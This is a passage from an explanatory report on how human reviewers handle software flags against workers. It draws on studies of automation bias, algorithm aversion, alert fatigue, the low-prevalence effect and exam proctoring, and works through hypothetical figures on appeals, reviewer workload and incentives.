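Another way to examine a review process is to count how many of its decisions are overturned on appeal, but a single reversal rate can be misleading because platforms deactivate workers for very different reasons. *FareShare* (2025), a paper about a tool that helps labour organisers estimate drivers' lost wages and contest deactivations, identifies three common causes at Uber and Lyft: safety complaints, problems with background checks or documents, and doubts about whether an account is genuine.

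A driver who loses access because of an expired licence can win an appeal by sending a new licence. The reversal might mean that the company's records were out of date, or that the original decision was right and the driver has since renewed the licence. A driver accused of speeding or harassment may have no comparable evidence to send, so an appeal may fail even if the accusation is false. *FareShare* notes that the companies lack standard classifications and clear thresholds for violations, which makes these cases hard to separate.

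Access to an appeal matters as well. *FareShare* reports that drivers received minimal notice and no due process until a 2021 ordinance and later laws introduced protections. A company may hear almost no appeals because its review process is excellent, or because workers do not know why they lost their accounts and see no way to object.

Even a perfectly accurate appeal panel would give a distorted picture of how many punished workers were innocent if only some of them appealed. The reviewer described earlier upheld 81 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so 55% of the 180 punished workers were innocent. In each case in the table below, 60 workers appeal and the panel always decides correctly.

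| Who appeals | Successful appeals | Reversal rate | Innocent share of all punished workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 innocent, 10 guilty | 50 | 83% | 55% |
| 20 innocent, 40 guilty | 20 | 33% | 55% |

Innocent workers might appeal more often because they are angry and expect to win. They might also appeal less often, if they have found other work or can't spend weeks on a dispute, while guilty workers with no alternative appeal in the hope of winning. No one can tell from the reversal rate alone which of these is happening.

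It does set some limits. Let *N* be the number of employment actions, *A* the number of appeals and *R* the number of successful ones. If the panel is always right, the share of all actions that rested on wrong flags must lie between

*R* ÷ *N* and (*R* + *N* − *A*) ÷ *N*

With 180 actions, 60 appeals and 50 reversals, between 28% and 94% of the actions were wrong. The lower limit assumes that everyone who did not appeal was guilty, and the upper limit assumes that they were all innocent. Even at the lower limit, the original review failed 50 people, which would be a serious problem for any employer that dismissed them.

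A high reversal rate on appeal is more informative than a low one. A low rate may only mean that the appeal panel repeated the first reviewer's mistakes, especially if it saw the same fraud score and the same file. A high rate is particularly useful if appeals succeed because workers provide information that the first reviewer could easily have requested. If an employer finds many such cases, it can have reviewers ask for that information before they uphold a flag.

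Surveys can reach workers who never appealed, but they have a similar difficulty. Drivers who lost an account unfairly may be especially keen to answer, and surveys usually have to rely on what drivers say happened. Surveys are more reliable for finding out whether workers received an explanation or spoke to a person than for establishing how many were innocent.

### When reviewers overrode the software

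People do sometimes notice that software is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answer calls about suspected child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These call screeners decide whether the county should investigate a family, with help from a risk score that software calculates from the county's records.

For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores without the screeners knowing. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

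The screeners could do this because they had other information. They had heard what the caller alleged, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the records contained several serious earlier reports but the score was low, a screener had a reason to doubt the score. In the three Uber drivers' cases, by contrast, there was no evidence that the reviewers in Kraków had heard from the drivers.

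The screeners' job also differed from reviewing a queue of fraud flags. They handled calls with low scores as well as high ones, so they could compare a worrying case with many ordinary ones. A reviewer who sees only accounts that software has labelled fraudulent has less chance to learn what innocent behaviour looks like. Deciding whether to investigate a family was also the screeners' profession before the score was added.

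The study measured whether screeners departed from mistaken scores. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to what is happening in a home, so the study does not prove that the screeners were right about each child. The result is still encouraging because experienced staff making real decisions did not simply defer to the score.

A careful person also had some chance of detecting the fault, because the family's history was available separately from the faulty score. A reviewer who sees only incomplete records, as with Amazon's mistaken no-show flags, has no such chance.

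## Does seeing a flag change the reviewer's judgement?

Seeing a flag usually changes the reviewer's judgement, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments. The call screeners in Allegheny County often departed from miscalculated risk scores, so people do not always defer to software. But a study of people at work can rarely establish what they would have decided without a score. In an experiment, researchers can find this out by showing similar cases with and without the machine's advice and comparing the decisions. The most relevant experiments concern hiring.

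### How a flag can mislead a careful person

The Uber driver's cancellation fees triggered a fraud flag. Someone who opened his trip log without knowing about the flag might notice long waits outside a station or a run of late-night trips. A reviewer opens the same log to find out whether he committed fraud, so fraud is the first explanation that comes to mind for whatever is in it.

When a reviewer sees the flag matters because people judge advice differently once they have a view of their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments on AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. It reports that people rely on a recommendation more if they see it before forming a hypothesis, and that people who form their own view first tend to use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. In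 a review queue, the reviewer almost always sees the flag first, because the flag is what creates the case.

The starting hypothesis narrows the search for evidence. A reviewer who suspects cancellation fraud will naturally look at the cancelled trips, and may never check whether the driver had set off towards the passengers. Software that highlights suspicious entries can make this worse. Ziadeh and Knoche describe how people who search through text or images grow tired and look only at what the AI has marked. A reviewer who does this might read 20 trip records and feel thorough, although the rule that raised the flag also selected all 20.

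Rejecting a flag can feel riskier to the reviewer than agreeing with it. A reviewer who rejects a correct flag is personally responsible for that decision if the driver keeps cheating. When a reviewer upholds a wrong flag, the blame falls partly on the software, and the driver may have no way to object. Employers can add to this imbalance by requiring a reason only when someone overrides the software, as Amazon did with "time off task".

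Loyalty to the employer may also discourage reviewers from rejecting flags. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, interviewed 13 human resources and banking professionals after a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Without such guidance, a reviewer may reasonably assume that the company bought the software because it wanted people to follow it.

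Diligent reviewers acting in good faith can still start from the flag, check the evidence it points to and hesitate to overrule it. These habits are sensible if flags are nearly always right but dangerous when most flags are wrong, as in the earlier invented example, where precision was 15%.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong output, such as upholding an unexcused-absence flag against someone on approved leave. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The invented software missed 10 of the 100 guilty workers, and a manager who assumes that everyone without a flag is honest will miss them too. An omission can also hurt a flagged worker if the reviewer gets no alert about an approved leave request in another program.

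The idea is older than current AI. Kahn and colleagues draw on psychological research from the 1990s, including the 1999 paper *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

### How closely people follow advice about job applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much biased recommendations affect people who screen job applicants. They analysed choices by 528 US adults recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and then chose three candidates to interview.

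Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two were white men, and the other two were men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose more people from one group than from the other. The researchers had asked 40 other people to rate the work histories and used those with the most similar scores, so there was no good reason to favour either group.

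Participants first chose without advice. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that treated the groups equally, moderately favoured one, or recommended candidates from only one. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked CVs. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that participants did |
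|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants favoured each group about equally often. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. They resisted only a little, and only when the AI ignored one group completely. Kyra Wilson said in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

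Carelessness does not easily explain the result. The researchers discarded every round in which a participant had picked the unqualified candidate, about 15% of the total, so in the remaining rounds participants had at least read enough to avoid him. Reviewers who distrust the AI may also still follow it. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its advice poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI still tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

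But the candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the advice, and we can't infer from the 90% figure that people would uphold 90% of wrong flags. No single choice was a mistake; the harm came from repeatedly breaking ties in the same direction. In contrast, whether a worker was on approved leave is a matter of fact, and a reviewer who finds the leave request has a strong reason to reject the flag. The experiment is more informative about borderline cases, such as a fraud accusation that depends on what a driver intended. If the file gives the reviewer little reason to decide either way, the software's label may determine the decision.

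### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

The Joint Research Centre's experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They had earlier asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much borrowed money to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

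About a third of the professionals decided without advice. Another third received grades from an AI that used the applicants' gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from an AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Most of the professionals made little use of the grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more money by always following the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), the European Commission's own summary, states that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, which means distrusting a machine's advice more than its record justifies.

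The advice still changed whom the professionals favoured. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women over men with similar characteristics. Those with the discriminatory AI, whose recommendations strongly favoured men, favoured men and also began to disfavour Italians. Those with the fair AI, which ignored gender, had no clear gender preference. Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had warned them about the latter.

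These results are compatible because a small effect adds up over many cases if it is always in the same direction. Suppose a fraud label makes reviewers slightly more suspicious, raising their chance of upholding a wrong flag from 20% to 25%. Across the 495 wrong flags in the invented example, the employer would punish about 25 more innocent workers. Anyone watching the reviewers would still see them reject most of the wrong flags and might conclude that the label had no effect.

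Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. If that were true of discipline, a manager who disliked a worker might accept a weak flag against her and reject the same flag against a friend. But the study gives the conclusion only limited support, because personal preferences affected choices about as much without an AI as with either version. The experiment is good evidence that the professionals had biases and weaker evidence that the AI increased the effect of those biases.

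The task was also artificial. The participants hire staff and approve loans professionally, but here they had to guess how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes. Some later questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the form of the AI's advice. They may have ignored the grades because the exercise seemed odd, and they might respond differently to software they used every day.

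### What people do in their own jobs

Experience with the actual task seems to matter. Ziadeh and Knoche noticed that experiments on automation bias often contradict one another, and sorted the studies by who took part and what task they did.

Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The tasks included predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and the participants had no particular knowledge of the subject or stake in the answer. Two more studies recruited experts but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Only three found automation bias among experts doing something like their usual job, and their evidence was much weaker. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field.

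The numbers are small, and Ziadeh and Knoche refer to nine studies with automation bias but describe ten. The studies also differ in what they asked people to do. Many that found a strong effect asked people to predict the future, which is hard and makes advice more attractive. The explanation is still plausible, because someone paid per small task has a reason to accept the machine's answer and move on, while a doctor or social worker knows that a mistake could harm someone.

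A study of the Danish job portal Jobindex supports this, although it measures something different. Jobindex recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has also given them an optional list of 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, analysed 58,765 vacancies to see how each way of working affected women's chances of being contacted. They divided the contact rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely than men to be contacted.

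If recruiters had simply contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was 0.813 when they searched without the list and 0.854 when they looked at the list and then searched. The recruiters therefore did not copy the AI's imbalance. Even the candidates they picked from its list were more balanced than its top recommendations, with a ratio of 0.791, and the candidates they found afterwards had a ratio of 0.876.

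The advantage of combining the two methods is less certain. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the ratios may partly reflect different kinds of job. Kaya and Bogers also report a gap of 0.063 between recruiters with and without the list, but the ratios in their table differ by only 0.041. Kaya works for Jobindex. The ratio measures only gender balance, so it can't show whether the recruiters contacted the best people.

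The recruiters' ability to look for other candidates may explain much of the difference from the University of Washington experiment. A Jobindex recruiter who found the list unsatisfactory could search the whole database, and viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy. Wilson and colleagues' participants had five CVs and four minutes. Many reviewers of workplace flags are probably closer to the participants' situation, especially if they can see only the flag and the log behind it.

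But experience does not always help. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

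More precise flags would still be better for workers overall, because fewer innocent people would enter the queue. But those who did might be less likely to get a careful review. If 98 of the last 100 flags were right, even a conscientious reviewer will find it hard to judge the next one with an open mind.

### Changing an answer already given

Kahn and colleagues had participants make their own decisions before seeing any advice. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the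 same task in 2022.

The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Both figures are far below those from the University of Washington experiment. The cadets and members of the public had already committed to an answer, and they could check the advice against a guide.

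Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the comparison can't establish this. The public took the test three years earlier and mostly outside the United States. In practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. There were only two possible answers, so 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI, but not for country or year.

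Across the experiment, participants changed their answers about as often when the advice supposedly came from an AI as when it supposedly came from a human analyst. Cadets did so in 6.5% of cases with an AI and 6.1% with a human, and the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Some of what looks like deference to software may therefore be ordinary willingness to accept a second opinion. If so, a manager who passes on a flag as her own suspicion could influence the next reviewer about as much as the software would.

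The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public responded almost equally to both descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but it means a vendor's claims about accuracy could affect even attentive reviewers. If the vendor tested its fraud software on one city's drivers, the label "extensively tested" might lead reviewers elsewhere to trust its flags more than they should.

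### What distrust costs

Algorithm aversion can cause harm too. A reviewer who rejects a sound flag may leave a dangerous driver on the road or let someone keep stealing from colleagues.

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, at about 45% of the trials they analysed. This figure is probably too high, because they counted a participant as averse if the AI was right and the participant did not change their answer. That would include anyone who had been right from the start, and the number of trials suggests that they did not remove those people. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all the easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, but there should be far fewer if only disagreements were counted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

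Automation bias and algorithm aversion harm different people. The hypothetical reviewer upholds 90% of the 90 right flags and 20% of the 495 wrong ones. Suppose that in some cases, chosen at random, this reviewer stops weighing the evidence and either accepts or rejects the flag automatically.

| Reviewer's behaviour | Guilty workers punished | Innocent workers punished | Share of punished workers who are guilty |
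|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs every flag | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Accepts 10% of flags automatically | 82 | 139 | 37% |
| Accepts 50% of flags automatically | 86 | 297 | 22% |
| Rejects 10% of flags automatically | 73 | 89 | 45% |

Accepting one flag in ten automatically catches about one more guilty worker and punishes about 40 more innocent ones. Rejecting one in ten automatically clears eight more guilty workers and spares ten more innocent ones. The effects differ because the queue contains far more wrong flags than right ones and the reviewer was already good at catching the guilty. If nearly all flags were right, automatic acceptance would do less damage and automatic rejection would mostly help the guilty.

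Which of the two tendencies is worse therefore depends on how precise the flags are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so an employer should not simply balance them as if they were equal. Reviewers also need a way to tell which flags are right. Telling them to be more sceptical is a crude solution because it may lead them to reject right flags as readily as wrong ones.

### Do these results apply to discipline?

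None of these experiments asked people to review an accusation of misconduct against a worker. The University of Washington researchers' Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argues that the problem is widespread, citing similar results from experiments on medical diagnosis and the perception of emotions. Disciplinary reviewers are therefore unlikely to be immune, but these results give little idea of how strongly a flag would affect them.

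Some differences between workplace review and experiments should make workplace reviewers more careful. Someone who decides whether to dismiss a worker can see how serious a mistake would be, while participants in a CV experiment know that nobody will lose a job. A manager may also know the worker and remember something that explains the flag, such as a broken scanner. A human resources officer who regularly investigates misconduct resembles the experts in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey, who showed little or no automation bias.

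Other differences probably make disciplinary reviewers more likely to defer than recruiters. A recommendation to interview someone is an opinion about who is best, while "suspected fraud" looks like a finding of fact and makes everything else in the file look suspicious. Recruiters choose among several people, so they can reject one recommendation and still have someone to hire. A disciplinary reviewer has to accept or reject a single accusation, and the employer may see a rejection as letting misconduct go unpunished.

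Disciplinary cases also resemble what Ziadeh and Knoche call inferential tasks, in which people try to explain a past event without all the relevant data. For example, a log can show that a driver cancelled 12 trips but not why. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when a case is uncertain or the evidence conflicts. That describes flags about intent much better than flags about attendance, which a reviewer can often settle by checking the leave system.

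The results for experts apply only if experts do the reviewing. A clerk in another country who has never driven a taxi, does not know the worker and must clear a fixed number of cases each day is more like the online workers in those experiments. That holds even if the employer calls the clerk specially trained, as Uber did with its reviewers in Kraków.

Reviewers also may not learn from experience which flags to distrust. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they had no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were correct. Reviewers of fraud flags may also lack feedback, because they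 may never hear from a wrongly accused driver again once he has lost access to the app.

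## What do heavy caseloads and rare misconduct do to reviewers?

Participants in the hiring and aircraft identification experiments had a fixed number of cases and no backlog, but workplace reviewers face a queue that keeps refilling. How carefully reviewers can judge a flag depends partly on how much time they have and partly on what earlier flags have led them to expect.

### How long a reviewer has for each flag

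Suppose the invented employer's 585 flags are one month's load, and two reviewers each have 120 hours a month to examine them, or about 25 minutes per flag. The employer, worried about missing guilty workers, then loosens the software's threshold for raising a flag. Wrong flags double from 495 to 990, while right flags, for simplicity, stay at 90. The reviewers now have 1,080 flags and about 13 minutes for each, and precision has fallen from 15% to 8%.

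Thirteen minutes may be plenty for an attendance flag. The reviewer has to open the leave system, compare the dates with the schedule and perhaps check whether the gate was recording swipes that morning. A fraud flag like the one on the Uber driver's cancellation fees takes longer, because the reviewer needs evidence beyond the flag itself, including the driver's account.

If an attendance check takes 10 minutes and a fraud check takes 45, the original queue of 400 attendance flags and 185 fraud flags takes about 205 hours to review. The times are guesses, and I assume the looser threshold doesn't change the ratio of attendance flags to fraud flags.

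| | Original threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per month | 585 | 1,080 |
| Hours available | 240 | 240 |
| Hours needed | 205 | 379 |
| Flags left over | 0 | About 400 |

Without a deadline, the backlog grows by about 400 flags a month, and anyone suspended before review waits longer and longer. With a deadline, an employer that treats unopened flags as upheld punishes about 363 innocent workers a month without anyone reading their cases. If it lets those flags lapse instead, about 33 guilty workers a month go unpunished.

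The reviewers could also meet the deadline by hurrying. If they still spend 10 minutes on each attendance flag, they have about 20 minutes for each fraud flag instead of the 45 it needs. They would probably skip the slowest step, asking the worker. The employer's records would then show that a person had reviewed every flag on time.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts as they become more numerous or more often wrong. Rare misconduct tends to cause both, because even accurate software raises many false alarms when nearly everyone is innocent. Computer security teams have the same problem with rare attacks, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes it as a main cause of their alert fatigue.

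Hospitals have some of the best figures on how people handle large numbers of alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact dangerously, software displays a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of these warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, but its estimate is in line with other findings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at the Belgian hospital UZ Leuven overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe".

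These rates don't measure carelessness, because a doctor can have good reason to override an alert. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may already have ordered the blood tests that would reveal a problem. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that evaluators judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Likewise, a reviewer who rejects 80% of workplace flags may be doing excellent work if 85% of the flags are wrong.

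Researchers have also been vague about what they are measuring. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They point out that if doctors were just worn out, they should override every type of alert at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of wrong dismissals but not the highest rate of dismissals overall. That looks more like misjudgement of one type of alert than general fatigue. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which few studies have done.

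There is less direct evidence that high volume causes alert fatigue than the term's frequent use suggests. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overriding than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses described their own behaviour at a single point in time, and those with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time. Whether or not volume causes fatigue, a reviewer with 240 hours available can't complete 379 hours of work.

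### Why people miss what they rarely see

Apart from the workload, rarity itself makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

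People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless object, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, compared these explanations by combining 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

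When targets are rare, searchers also examine fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" faster, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays. The equivalent in a review queue would be a reviewer who opens one record, finds what they expected and closes the case.

Rarity could lead reviewers to clear guilty workers or to confirm flags against innocent ones, depending on which kind of worker is rare in the queue. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked 78 people, including 24 with professional experience of checking IDs, whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants accepted more fake IDs when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched, and rejected more genuine ones when 90% were. The professionals showed the same pattern, though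 24 is a small number to divide among several conditions.

In the hypothetical queue, only 15% of flags are right, so reviewers who knew this would lean towards rejecting flags and would clear some guilty workers. In a queue where 95% of flags are right, innocent workers are rare, and reviewers would be more likely to miss the evidence that clears them. Both queues could come from an employer with very little misconduct, because the share of correct flags depends on how well the software filters cases before review.

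Reviewers may not know how often their flags are right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical experts to pick out abnormal blood cells. After the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, participants who were told after each answer whether it was correct became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Those without feedback changed little or not at all. Experts shifted in the same direction as novices, but less.

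Without feedback, rarity can even make people harsher. In one experiment from *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants acted as members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would previously have approved. In a simpler version, participants judged whether dots were blue, and their standard shifted even when the researchers paid them to keep it constant. Similarly, after serious fraud declines, misconduct reviewers could start to treat odd routes or long breaks as fraud. Lyu and colleagues caution that this effect is weaker and less consistent than the low-prevalence effect, particularly when the standard for what counts as a target is clear.

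Disciplinary reviewers who get no feedback must estimate how common guilt is from other sources, such as the vendor's claims. A reviewer who hears that the software is "95% accurate" could easily conclude that 95% of the people in the queue are guilty, even if most of them are innocent.

### Exam flags, read and unread

Software that watches students during online exams is a closer comparison than baggage or blood cells, because each flag is an accusation of misconduct against a person. The proctoring company ProctorU used to sell a cheap service in which software sent flags straight to instructors, on condition that the instructors reviewed them. Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* reports that schools and testing authorities reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions. A separate audit at the University of Iowa found that faculty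 reviewed 14%.

The institution had to decide whether a student was guilty, so most unread flags probably led to nothing. But some instructors may have acted on a report without watching the recording. ProctorU's founder, Jarrod Morgan, told Inside Higher Ed that it was "not appropriate for AI to be making decisions", which suggests he saw this as a danger. ProctorU also had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, because it was replacing the cheap service with one that used its own human proctors.

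The California bar exam had a different outcome. Software and human proctors flagged over 3,000 people, more than a third of those who sat the exam. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, further review cleared 98% of them and implicated 47. This is encouraging because the bar did not punish everyone in a very large queue of mostly wrong flags. But the exam company, ExamSoft, had told the US Senate that trained people reviewed flags before the institution received them. If they did so for this exam, that early review removed very few wrong flags, and the examinees depended on the final review to clear them.

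*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) reports an experiment on how proctors handle false flags. The researchers work for Duolingo, whose online English test uses software to detect "copy-typing", or typing out text from another source. They attached fake copy-typing flags to 170 sessions that had already passed the security review, and mixed these sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them. The proctors rejected only half of the fake flags.

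Duolingo then changed its guidelines. The old ones listed irregular typing as a sign of copy-typing. The software had already analysed typing, so a proctor could "confirm" a flag by noticing the pattern that was supposed to have caused it. The new guidelines removed this sign and told proctors to uphold a flag only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second set of 170 sessions a few months later, proctors rejected 71% of the fake flags.

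Proctors also rejected 13% of genuine flags, up from 9%. Nobody had established which genuine flags were right, so the additional rejections may have cleared cheaters, innocent test takers or both. Belzak and colleagues did not randomly assign the guidelines either, so another change between the two periods could explain the results. Still, this is the best evidence here that a default matters, because proctors apparently upheld far fewer false accusations when a lack of evidence clearly meant rejection.

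The old guidelines may also have left more room for prejudice. Under them, proctors rejected an estimated 68% of fake flags on Western test takers but only 18% of those on Chinese test takers. Under the new guidelines, they rejected an estimated 87% and 71%, respectively. Each group had 30 people or fewer in each period, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the 50-point gap under the old guidelines is large enough to take seriously.

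### What pushes an overloaded reviewer towards yes or no

Even if doctors override 80% of alerts, busy managers won't necessarily dismiss most flags, because doctors and disciplinary reviewers start from opposite positions. A doctor has already decided to prescribe a drug when the alert appears. Overriding it lets the doctor carry on with the plan, often after choosing a stock reason. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that one of the most common was "Will monitor", which gives little insight into the doctor's reasoning. To accept the alert, the doctor has to find another treatment.

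A doctor who gets a drug alert already has a plan for the patient, knows the patient, and has to answer for what happens if a needed drug is withheld. A disciplinary reviewer has no such plan for the flagged worker and, if based in a distant office, may never meet them. The case exists because of the flag, and upholding it may be the quickest way to finish. A tired person in either job will probably choose whatever takes the least effort, which means dismissing the alert in a hospital and may mean upholding the flag in a workplace.

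The employer decides much of this when it sets the default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. When nobody read an exam flag, usually no one was accused. But in Michigan's unemployment system, and in Amazon's attendance system as Lyster's lawsuit describes it, a person who didn't reply could be penalised, so inattention by staff could result in a penalty instead of preventing one.

The consequences for the reviewer matter as well. Let *q* be the share of flags that the reviewer believes are right, *M* the trouble the reviewer expects for letting a guilty worker go, and *W* the trouble for punishing an innocent one. A reviewer who has no time to read the file, and wants only to stay out of trouble, will uphold it if

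*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *W*

With 90 correct flags for every 495 wrong ones, this reviewer upholds every flag if *M* is more than 5.5 times *W*. *M* could easily be that large, because clearing a guilty worker often feels riskier than punishing an innocent one. If workers can appeal and the employer traces each successful appeal back to the reviewer, *W* rises, which gives the reviewer a reason to reject doubtful flags.

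Laboratory evidence supports the general idea that payoffs shift people's errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, though how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward. An employer shouldn't build a review process that works only if reviewers act against their own interests, even though reviewers care about more than rewards and blame, and many would refuse to punish someone without reading the file.

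Performance targets can unintentionally push reviewers toward whichever decision takes less time. Assuming 20 working days a month, the two reviewers each need to close about 15 flags a day to keep up with the original queue. If their manager demands 25, they have less than 15 minutes for each. Upholding a flag will usually be quicker if it takes only a click and a rejection requires a written explanation. If upholding means drafting a warning letter and meeting the worker, the same target might lead reviewers to dismiss flags unread.

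A target for agreement with the software would be worse. Suppose the employer tells reviewers to overturn no more than 10% of flags, perhaps because it believes a higher rate would mean they are too lenient. They can then reject only 58 of the 585. Even if every rejection clears an innocent worker, the other 437 innocent workers are punished. More skill or time could not fix this, because the target would suit only software that is far more precise.

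### More reviewers or better flags?

The employer could clear the longer queue by doubling its staff to four reviewers. They would have 480 hours for the 379 hours of work that the looser threshold creates, so they could examine every flag properly and meet the deadline. This is better than leaving 400 flags unread. But if all four are as good as the skilled reviewer described earlier, who upholds 20% of wrong flags, they would punish 198 innocent workers, twice as many as two such reviewers would under the original threshold.

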